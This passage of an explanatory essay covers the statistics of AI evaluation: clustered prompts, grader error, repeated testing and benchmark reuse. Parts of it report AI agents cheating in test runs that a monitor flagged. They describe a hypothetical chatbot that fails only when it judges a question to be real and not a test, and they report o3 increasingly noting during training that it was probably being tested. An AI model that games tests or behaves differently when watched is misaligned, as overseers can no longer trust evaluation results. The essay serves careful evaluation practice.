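Without the factor in brackets, this would be the variance for *n* independent cases. Statisticians call that factor the *design effect*, and *n* divided by it is the *effective sample size*. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect for families of 25 is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the company's 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. The reduction is this large, even with a weak correlation, because each prompt is correlated with 24 others.

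Writing more versions of each question adds little evidence. With 50 versions of each, the company would have 2,000 prompts, but they would provide only as much evidence as 339 independent ones. With 40 questions, that effective size could never exceed 40/0.1, or 400, however many versions the company added. Adding another 40 questions with 25 versions each would double the effective size from 294 to 588.

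The correlation depends on how the versions differ. In Qiu's experiment with mathematics problems, scores varied about as much as if each template had supplied only one problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found much weaker correlations in a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four. For the 12 best of the 18 models tested, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, so the 544 questions were about as informative as 340 to 428 independent ones. In most families where one of these models failed at all, it had trouble with only one of the four questions. These figures may not apply to other sets of variants, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

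An evaluator can calculate a standard error without knowing ρ. If the families are equal in size, the evaluator computes the failure share in each of the 40 families, takes the standard deviation of those 40 shares, and divides it by √40. *Cluster-robust* standard errors extend this to families of different sizes. Kelly and colleagues used a bootstrap that redraws whole families instead of single questions. Evaluators need a method like these whenever cases enter the sample in groups, such as questions about one document or turns in one conversation. These methods work badly when there are only a few groups or when hardly any group contains a failure.

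### When none of the related cases fails

If the chatbot passes all 1,000 prompts, every family has the same pass rate, so the cluster-robust standard error is zero and useless. The results also contain no information about ρ, so the company has to estimate it from another source, such as tests of an earlier version.

It can then use a *beta-binomial* model, in which every family has its own failure rate. These rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with average *p* and a spread that depends on ρ. The probability that all *m* members of a family pass is the product of

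1 − *p* / (1 + *i*ρ/(1−ρ)), for *i* = 0, 1, …, *m*−1.

The first factor is 1 − *p*, as for a single case. Later factors are closer to 1, because each pass makes it more likely that the family is easy. The upper limit on *p* is the value at which the product, raised to the power of the number of families, equals 5%.

For 40 families of 25 prompts with ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.61%. Treating all 1,000 prompts as independent gives 0.30%, which is too optimistic. Using the effective size of 294 in the zero-failure formula gives 1.01%, which is too cautious for this model because the design effect was derived for the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The 0.61% limit also depends on the assumed beta curve. If about 8% of the families instead fail 11% of the time and the others never fail, the limit rises to 0.82%, although ρ is still 0.1.

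A company that has no estimate of ρ can count each family as one trial. If forty families show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.2%, which holds even if all the cases in each family pass or fail together.

### More prompts or more runs

Repeated runs of one prompt are also a cluster, with ρ being the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. For the chatbot in the first section, that share was 0.0425/0.0475, or 0.89. Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but they give only as much information as 331 independent ones. Extra runs reduce only the chance variation in the chatbot's answers, while extra questions also reduce the variation that comes from which questions were sampled.

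*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. The agent succeeded in 103 of the 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. Across all eight runs per task, it never solved 83 tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The binomial formula, which treats the 512 runs as independent, gives a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points for a session's score. But the variation within tasks was only 34% of the binomial variance, so the standard deviation for repeat sessions on the same tasks should be about 1.0 point.

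The remaining 66% comes from differences between tasks. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, ρ is therefore about 0.66 and the design effect for four runs is about 3, which makes the standard deviation 3.0 points. The binomial figure overstates how much the score would vary on a rerun and understates the uncertainty about how the agent will do on new tasks.

The same error can make a large benchmark result look far more precise than it is. Kelly and colleagues ran each of their 544 questions six times per model, for 3,264 answers per model. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right. If its answers were independent, the 95% margin would be 0.5 points either way. Redrawing whole families of questions gave a margin of 1.5 points, about what 370 independent answers would give.

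Repeated runs are still useful for finding prompts that fail only sometimes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama, the label from a single run matched the label based on many runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next word, and 90.3% at the highest temperature.

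Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used more runs. The design called for four models, including GPT-4o, and about 225 safety and security prompts, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. In a preliminary phase that ran each prompt 100 times on one small model, 5.5% of responses failed at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater concludes that models with similar scores on one to three runs can have quite different failure rates. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more runs, because the short test used a three-level score and only temperature zero, while the long test counted failures and also used higher temperatures.

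If the prompts are a random sample, testing each one once gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. But single runs can't show whether a 5% failure rate comes from 5% of prompts that always fail or from all prompts failing 5% of the time. In the first case, repeating a harmful request that the model has refused never works. In the second, someone who tries any harmful request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the model to comply at least once.

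Running each prompt a hundred times also doesn't make up for having few prompts. Broadwater treats every response as an independent trial, but another version of the study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), warns that uncertainty estimates based on this assumption may be too optimistic. That warning is about technical links between responses, such as a shared server, but for a claim about other prompts, the larger problem is that the study tested only 225. At temperature zero, most prompts give the same result every time, so 22,500 responses provide little more information than 225 would.

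### Right once and right every time

Some users need a model that is right on every attempt, for instance because it runs unattended. Kelly and colleagues therefore estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly in each of four runs, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families on average. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on complete families.

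Such a drop is mostly arithmetic, and it would be larger if the answers were independent. A model that is right 97.8% of the time would then get all 16 answers in a family right with a probability of 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right in 92.4% of families because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. This concentration leaves more families free of errors, but it also makes the model's average score less certain.

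Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions with mixed results. Asking every version once would reveal the questions a model always gets wrong, but finding those with mixed results takes repeated runs. There are no equivalent human scores, because nobody asked one person the same thing four times. However, four people each tried the original question from every family, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136.

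### Two rates in one report

When an evaluator collects several responses to each prompt, the share of prompts with a failure can be very different from the share of responses that are failures. In 2023, Anthropic tested its model Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts, including some known tricks for getting round safeguards. According to Gizmodo, the model gave a response that the developers considered harmful to four of the prompts (1.2%).

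Suppose the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted a prompt as a failure if any of its responses was harmful. Four failed prompts could then mean anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The share of prompts that fail also depends on how many responses the testers collect for each one. A prompt that draws a harmful response 10% of the time has a 10% chance of failing after one response and a 41% chance after five. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* (2023) reports that the model was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses, but doesn't explain whether that refers to prompts or to responses.

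There are more possible units for an agent, which may take hundreds of actions in one task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in the records of agents' test runs. As AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes, this monitor labelled both whole runs and single actions. An agent that breaks a rule once in each run of 200 actions cheats in 100% of its runs and in 0.5% of its actions. (What should count as one piece of behaviour is a harder question, which a later section takes up.)

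Runs in the same test scenario are also related. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 40 times in each of 25 scenarios and finds cheating in 20 of the 1,000 runs, or 2%, and all 20 occurred in one scenario that offers an easy shortcut. The 1,000 runs support a precise claim only about those 25 scenarios. For a claim about other scenarios, the evaluator has just 25 observations, one of which showed cheating. By the exact method, up to 18% of similar scenarios could have the same problem, and even this limit requires the 25 to be a random sample of scenarios.

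### Mistakes by the grader

The company's reviewer needs five minutes per answer, so the company may want to use a language model as the grader. Suppose that 0.1% of the answers are really bad, and that the grader flags 90% of the bad answers but also 1% of the good ones. It will then flag

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

of all answers, about eleven times the true failure rate. More than nine out of ten flagged answers are good.

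If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. Let *s* be the share of bad answers that the grader flags and *f* the share of good answers that it flags. With a true failure rate *p*, the share of flagged answers is *q* = *sp* + *f*(1−*p*), and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. Here it gives (1.09% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true rate.

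The correction is unreliable when failures are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Among 10,000 answers, the grader would flag 109 on average, but the count could easily fall anywhere from 89 to 129, which would put the corrected failure rate anywhere from −0.1% to 0.3%. A small mistake about the grader is just as harmful. If the company thinks the grader flags 1.1% of good answers when it really flags 1%, the estimated failure rate falls to slightly below zero.

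A human can remove false alarms by checking every flagged answer, but this doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches a share *s* of failures, the chance that a case fails and the company notices is *sp*. A test with no confirmed failures therefore puts a limit on *sp*, and dividing that limit by *s* gives the limit on *p*. With 300 answers, the limit on *p* rises from 0.99% to 1.1% if the grader catches 90% of failures, and to 2% if it catches half. To bring the limit down to 1% with the 90% grader, the company needs 332 answers, compared with 299 for a perfect grader.

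The company also has to measure *s*, which requires examples of real failures. If the grader catches 45 of 50 known failures, *s* could still be as low as 80%, and the limit becomes 1.24%. Each of the two steps has a 5% chance of error, so the company can guarantee only 90% confidence in the combined claim. Known failures may also be easier to spot than unknown ones. AISI estimated how often its monitor missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had identified, and advises readers to treat its cheating rates as lower bounds.

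Checking only the answers that a grader marked wrong can't reveal wrong answers that it accepted. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a language model graded the answers, and a second model reviewed those marked wrong. The review suggested that 3% of these might be defensible, or about 0.3% of all answers. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that the grader rarely rejected correct answers. But the review did not include the roughly 53,000 answers that the grader had accepted, so it can't show how many of those were wrong.

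Testing more cases does not remove a grader's bias either, because the same grader tends to make the same mistake on similar answers. When Larsen had two models label the same responses, they agreed on 89.1%. Llama gave mixed results on 32% of the prompts by one grader's labels and 27.3% by the other's. At temperature zero, 81 prompts changed label for Qwen 2.5, at least nine of them only because the grading was inconsistent. Kaur concludes more generally that a test can only limit the failure rate as the scoring rule defines it. A grader that also flags borderline answers produces a higher failure rate for the same model.

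### Correcting a machine grader with human labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses error rates that someone measured earlier, perhaps on different cases. *Prediction-powered inference*, the method from the previous section that corrects an AI judge with human ratings, measures the grader's errors on the population in question. Its estimate is

average machine grade over all cases + average of (human grade − machine grade) over a random sample.

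The second term estimates how far the machine's average grade is from the average a person would have given, so the result is right on average over repeated samples even if the machine is a poor grader. Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. The formula requires the human-graded cases to be a probability sample, for the reason given in the previous section.

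How much the machine helps depends on how common failures are. Suppose 20% of the company's 100,000 answers contain some minor fault. A machine that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers will flag 18.8% of all the answers. In a random sample of 2,000, the reviewer's fault rate will be about 1.2 percentage points higher than the machine's on average, and adding that difference to 18.8% gives the correct 20%. Because the two disagree on only 2.8% of the answers, the differences between their grades vary much less than the reviewer's grades do. The 2,000 human grades therefore give an estimate as precise as about 11,500 would without the machine.

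If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the same machine makes the estimate worse. Nearly all its disagreements with the human grades are false alarms, which are ten times as common as real failures, and the variance is ten times what it would be with the 2,000 human grades alone. Kawano and colleagues use a refined version that multiplies the machine's grades by a weight calculated from the sample. The weight shrinks towards zero if the machine's grades are of little use. In this example, the best weight is about 0.08, and it reduces the variance by 7% compared with using no machine.

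For rare failures, the company would do better to have a person check all 1,089 flagged answers and a random sample of the others. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90 failures among the flagged answers and finds none in 3,000 of the rest. The 90 failures are 0.09% of the log, and by the rule of three, at most about 0.1% of the unflagged answers are bad. The upper limit on the failure rate for the whole log is therefore 0.19%, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about the answers the machine passed. A plain random sample of the same total size would typically contain four failures, for an upper limit of 0.22%, so flagging answers by machine has saved little work.

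None of these methods corrects the human grades, so a lenient reviewer still makes the estimate too low.

### Guarantees for the grader

A company could also ask for a guarantee that the grader is seldom wrong. If it tests a finished grader on a fresh random sample of human-labelled answers, the usual limits for random samples apply. But human labels are scarce, so developers would like to train the grader on the same ones. A good result may then show only that the grader has fitted those examples.

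Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid holding back labels by making the grader's training very simple. They start from an existing safety classifier and adjust it with so few numbers that a short string of bits describes the whole adjustment. A simpler version of their argument shows why this helps. With *b* bits there are at most 2ᵇ possible graders. Allowing each one a δ/2ᵇ chance of looking misleadingly good keeps the total chance of error at δ, whichever grader the training picks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate is then at most the observed one plus

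√((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*)).

With 10,000 labelled answers and 95% confidence, the addition is 14 percentage points for 576 bits and 5.4 points for 80 bits. In one of their configurations, Lamb and colleagues went from 576 to 80 bits by storing a single scaling factor for the whole model instead of one per layer. Their actual formula gives tighter limits than these.

The guarantee requires independent samples from a fixed source. The company therefore has to recalculate the guarantee if it changes the chatbot, its instructions or its temperature setting, or if customers start asking different questions. For a new version of the chatbot, the company would need new labels before it could rely on the old grader.

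Even a valid guarantee about the grader's overall error rate is of little use for measuring rare failures. If 0.1% of answers are bad, a grader that passes everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The true failure rate can exceed the share of flagged answers by as much as the grader's error rate. If that error rate is guaranteed to be at most 5%, the company could not claim a failure rate below 5%, even if the grader flagged nothing.

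## What if the evaluator chooses the claim or the tests after seeing results?

The calculations so far assume that, before seeing any answers, the company decided what to count, how many questions to draw and what result would be good enough. If the answers influence those decisions, the stated confidence can be wrong, even with a random sample and a perfect grader.

Peirce's rule of *predesignation* requires an investigator to decide which property to look for before examining the sample. In *Reasoning from Samples*, Peirce shows what can happen otherwise by taking the first name on each of five pages of a biographical dictionary. One of these eminent men has no known dates. Three of the other four were born in a year ending in zero, and all four died on a day of the month divisible by three. Someone generalising from these four would conclude that three-quarters of eminent men are born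 in years ending in zero, when the real share is one in ten.

Peirce considered the draw quite random, so the error did not come from the sampling. The chance that four given people all died on such days is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. That would be remarkable if Peirce had predicted it, but someone who checks hundreds of arithmetical properties should expect to find several that are just as unlikely. Peirce (1923), in *Chance, Love, and Logic*, a posthumous collection of essays, proves that any group of things shares some property that nothing else has. Any two things, for example, share the property of being one or the other of them. An investigator who chooses the property after seeing the sample can therefore always find one that fits the whole sample and nothing outside it.

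The same thing can happen with the chatbot. Suppose it fails on 2.7% of questions, whatever their form, and on 8 of the 300 in the sample. Suppose also that a feature unrelated to failure, such as whether a question has an even number of words, splits the sample roughly in half. The chance that all eight failures land in the same half is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. An analyst who tries 300 such features has about a 90% chance of finding one that puts all the failures in one half. The other half then has about 150 questions and no failures, so the zero-failure formula gives a limit of 2.0% for questions of that kind, although their true failure rate is 2.7%.

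For Peirce, an analyst who notices a pattern in the results can treat it as a suggestion but must test it on a second sample. He also counted a property as predetermined if it is so important or obvious that investigators would check it in any sample. A conclusion about such a property is acceptable, but less secure than if the investigator had chosen only that property in advance.

The modern form of the rule is preregistration, which means publicly filing the plan before the test. Kaur asks AI laboratories to register the categories of harm, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. OpenAI's team did something similar with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. Preregistration takes little effort, but a company that notices something unexpected has to draw a new sample before it can make a claim about it.

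### Twenty claims from one test

Testing many claims raises the chance of publishing a false one, even if the company fixes them all in advance. Suppose it tests the chatbot on 20 topics, with 299 questions each, and publishes a 1% limit on the failure rate for each topic that has no failures. If the true failure rate is just over 1% in every topic, each topic has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the tests are also independent, the chance of publishing at least one false limit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

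The usual correction uses the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5%, the evaluator can allow each topic an error chance of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. The zero-failure formula then requires ln(400)/ε cases per topic, or about 6/ε instead of 3/ε. At a tolerance of 1%, that is 597 questions per topic instead of 299. The correction holds even if the tests are not independent. Even 1,000 topics would need only about 10/ε cases each.

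The company doesn't always need the correction. If it has decided to release the chatbot only when all 20 topics pass, 299 questions per topic are enough. A chatbot that is over the limit in any topic has at most a 5% chance of passing that topic, and so at most a 5% chance of release. A customer who only ever asks about one topic can also use that topic's limit without the correction, as long as the customer did not choose the topic because of its good result.

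### Drawing again until the result is clean

A company that dislikes a result can repeat the whole test. By Kaur's figures, a system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure. If the evaluator may run up to three such batches and report the first clean one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.406³, or 93%. The report of 520 random prompts without a failure would be accurate, so a reader who doesn't know about the other batches can't tell anything is wrong.

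Leaving out the bad batches may not improve the company's result. A batch of 520 prompts with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. If the company had planned on 1,560 prompts from the start and found two failures, the upper limit would have been 0.40%.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by letting people vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. The best of several scores is too high on average, because luck as well as quality affects which version scores highest.

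The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With margins that size, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

Real versions also differ in quality, and then part of the gain from choosing the best is genuine. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed a claim that private testing could add 100 points or more, saying that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. It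 also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this misses the main point, since companies can still use the scores to choose which model to release. Scoring the chosen model only on votes cast after the choice would remove the gain from luck, but it would mean waiting for new votes.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The company can also keep adding questions to the same sample until the result is good enough. With 95% confidence, the exact method puts the failure rate at no more than 1% after 299 questions with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. A chatbot with a failure rate just over 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests if the company picked that test in advance. If the company instead starts with 299 questions and adds enough to reach the next test each time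 the chatbot fails, the chance of passing rises to 7.6% by the second test and about 12% by the fifth. By adding enough questions, the company can bring that chance as close to 100% as it likes for a chatbot barely over the 1% limit.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval is only guaranteed to have its stated chance of containing the true value if the number of cases is fixed in advance. An evaluator who wants to check the results as they come in needs a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals, one after each case, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value.

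One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against the statement that the failure rate is 1% or more. The gambler starts with 1 dollar. Each acceptable answer multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of 0.8%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At higher failure rates, the gambler loses on average. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, someone who starts such a game with 1 dollar and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The company can therefore look after every answer and claim the 1% limit, with 95% confidence, as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars.

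This takes 373 questions if the chatbot answers all of them acceptably, 574 with one failure and 775 with two. The corresponding fixed-size tests take 299, 473 and 628, so an evaluator who wants to be free to stop at any time needs between a fifth and a quarter more questions. To get a whole interval, the evaluator runs a bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

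In 2026, several groups applied this idea to AI systems. Hsu and Shekhar use it to estimate a new model's score on a fixed benchmark. The evaluator uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, and can choose each question based on the answers so far. The guarantee still holds because the evaluator knows every question's chance of selection, never sets it to zero, and weights the answers accordingly. (A later section describes how to use the same weighting to test likely failures more often.) Bad predictions only make the interval shrink more slowly. On some of the datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate rules. *CELEUS* (2026) splits the permitted chance of error between estimating the failure rate on a pool of questions and generalizing from that pool to the population.

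*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing programs that improve themselves. In each round, the program proposes several edited copies of itself, tests them on a fixed set of tasks and keeps at most one. The evaluator therefore tests many claims over many rounds and can stop early, and the method keeps the total chance of error within a single limit. All the copies attempt the tasks in the same random order, so the evaluator has to score the current program on each task only once. The method also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the results, and bets only on the differences from those predictions. In six recorded runs in which a small language model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. A cruder method, which assumes the worst about every missing score,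 needed 39.9%.

The guarantee covers only the fixed tasks. A program that keeps whichever edits do well on those tasks could improve only on them, so Wang and colleagues also ran the final versions on new tasks. Accuracy had risen on those too.

### Repairing the system on its own test

Developers want to see the failures so that they can fix them. Suppose the chatbot fails on 9 of the 300 questions, the developers correct those answers, and the next version passes all 300. If each correction affects only its own question, the failure rate on the log of 100,000 may have fallen only from 3% to 2.991%. If the corrections removed general misunderstandings, it may have fallen much further. The rerun can't distinguish these cases. A fresh sample of 299 questions would support a new claim, but it would take the reviewer another 25 hours, and the developers would then want to see those failures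 too.

Keeping the questions secret helps, but someone can still learn something about them from scores alone. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Someone submits 500 answer sheets filled in by coin toss, reverses all the answers on every sheet that scores below half, and then combines the sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 71% on the hidden test and about 50% on any other. This is a variant of an attack that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described in 2015.

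One response is to work out in advance how often developers may use a test. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models* describes a system that tests every new version of a model automatically. In one example, the developers want to know a model's accuracy to within one percentage point (ε), with a 0.01% chance of error (δ). The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) labelled cases, or about 46,000. If the system tests 32 models and reveals the results only at the end, the union bound divides δ by 32, which raises the number to 63,000.

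If the developers learn after each test whether the model passed, they can adapt the next model to that result. There are 2³² possible sequences of 32 pass/fail results, and each could lead to a different model, so the calculation divides δ by 2³². The test set then needs nearly 157,000 labelled cases, whereas a fresh sample of 63,000 for each of the 32 tests would require about two million. After the 32nd test, the system raises an alarm and the developers can use the old cases to improve the model.

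A company can do much better by retiring the test as soon as a version passes. Until then, the developers hear only "failed", so only one sequence of answers can lead to each version, and the ordinary union bound applies. For the chatbot, a zero-failure test that up to ten versions may attempt needs about ln(10/0.05)/ε cases, or 528 at a tolerance of 1%. This works only if the reviewer doesn't tell the developers which questions failed or how many, so they need other questions to find out what to repair.

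In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more flexible arrangement called the *reusable holdout*. The developers have their own set of cases, and a custodian has a hidden set. When the developers ask how well a model does, the custodian computes its score on both sets. If the two scores are close, the custodian reports the score from the developers' set, which tells them very little about the hidden cases. If the scores differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the custodian reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and can do this only a fixed number of times. The noise prevents any single hidden case from having much influence on the reply.

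The noise makes the answers less precise, so the hidden set has to be larger. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, for a given precision, these methods need a test set that grows with the square root of *k*, the number of models, if developers choose each model based on earlier answers. If they choose all the models in advance, it grows only with the logarithm of *k*. For leaderboards, Blum and Hardt's Ladder method keeps the logarithmic growth even when developers use earlier scores to choose models. It publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so most submissions reveal almost nothing.

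Most benchmarks now report scores for several tasks, so a model can be best in many ways. Allouah and Duchi prove that a number of criteria proportional to log *k* is enough to bring back the square root. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted up to 32,768 random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules that did well. When the leaderboard revealed only new record scores, their final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged across the benchmarks. That figure rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard revealed scores by task for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks.

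### How much has reuse distorted results?

These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. The older evidence is reassuring. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years to compare models, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones. A study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle also found little overfitting, although thousands of teams can enter the same competition. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these results deeply surprising. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, much as the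 Ladder would make them do.

However, these findings are mainly about rankings. In Recht and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, not to overfitting. The drop might not matter to a buyer choosing between two models, since both would lose about the same amount of accuracy. But a claim that a failure rate is below 1% is about the rate itself, and a change of that size would make it false, whatever the cause.

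The reassuring studies also didn't isolate the effect of adjusting the settings of every model in a comparison on the test set itself. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, this practice is common, and researchers may assume it is fair as long as everyone does it.

### A hundred probes, one trial

Some tests depend on the tester reacting to results. An expert trying to get harmful instructions out of a model will send a prompt, study the refusal and use it to write the next prompt. If none of 100 such prompts succeeds, the zero-failure formula does not justify claiming that at most 3% of prompts would succeed, because the expert did not draw the prompts from any population and each one depended on the answers before it. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires another tester, or the same automated procedure with a new seed, to start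 from the beginning without knowing what happened in the first.

One unsuccessful campaign provides almost no evidence when treated as a zero-failure test. With *n* = 1, the upper limit on the share of campaigns that would succeed is 95%. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 independent campaigns, all unsuccessful.

A single campaign can still be strong evidence if the evaluator knows how good the testers are. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. Failure is therefore nine times as likely if the model is acceptable, so a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe model gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to change the odds as much. But if the campaign succeeds 85%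 of the time against acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5.

To measure the 90%, the testers must try the same procedure on a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

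## Does the guarantee hold when the system can tell that it is being tested?

All the limits so far depend on the chatbot answering a question in the test as it would answer the same question from a customer. Random selection makes the 300 questions representative of the log, but it can't ensure this, because all 300 answers still come from a test. If the test server has no customer accounts, or a question about tomorrow's delivery carries last month's date, the chatbot's input differs slightly from what it would receive in use, and it may respond differently.

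*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption formally. A response depends on the task and its context, which includes the surrounding instructions, tools and formatting. The paper compares the average result for the same tasks in test-like contexts and in contexts that resemble real use. A test result carries over to real use unchanged only if the two averages are equal.

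Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of the questions it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 98% of test questions, the evaluator measures a failure rate of 0.02 × 5%, or 0.1%. If it also misclassifies 5% of real questions as tests, its failure rate with customers is 0.95 × 5%, or 4.75%, which is 47.5 times as high.

As with the heater questions, a sample of 300 will then usually contain no failures, and the company will claim a limit of 1%. Testing more questions doesn't help. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 failures, for a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.12%, but this is a precise estimate of the failure rate during testing rather than in actual use.

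Only the tests that the chatbot fails to recognise, about six of the 300, provide evidence. If the company knew both recognition rates, and the unrecognised questions were no easier than the rest, 300 answers without a failure would support an upper limit of about 47% on the failure rate in use.

If an evaluator mixes realistic cases into the test but reports only the average, a system that behaves well only in tests can get the same score as one that behaves equally well in tests and in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary systems. One always behaves well in tests and never in use, and the other behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50% on an equal mix of the two contexts, so the evaluator has to report each context separately to distinguish them.

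Some conclusions hold even if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. A failure in a test still shows that the system can fail under those conditions, and an upper limit on the failure rate still holds if the test is known to cause more failures than real use does.

### The Volkswagen emissions test

US regulators used to approve cars largely on the basis of laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen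 oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap in 2014 by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit when tested on rollers. A BMW diesel mostly stayed within the limit on the same kind of drive, so road conditions alone did not explain the excess.

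Testing a larger random sample of Volkswagens on the rollers would not have exposed the cheating, because every car had the same software. A random speed schedule would have been harder to recognise, but the software could still have detected the rollers from a steering wheel that never turned. The regulators had in effect judged laboratory runs and road trips to be exchangeable, but the software had information that distinguished them. A test therefore needs cases that the tested party can't predict, and it must look like ordinary use while it runs. Since 2017, the European Union has required road tests before it approves new types of car.

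Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, but something similar can arise in a language model without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the training of OpenAI's model o3. One phase aimed only to make the model more capable, and its training included no *alignment tests* (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Over that phase, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

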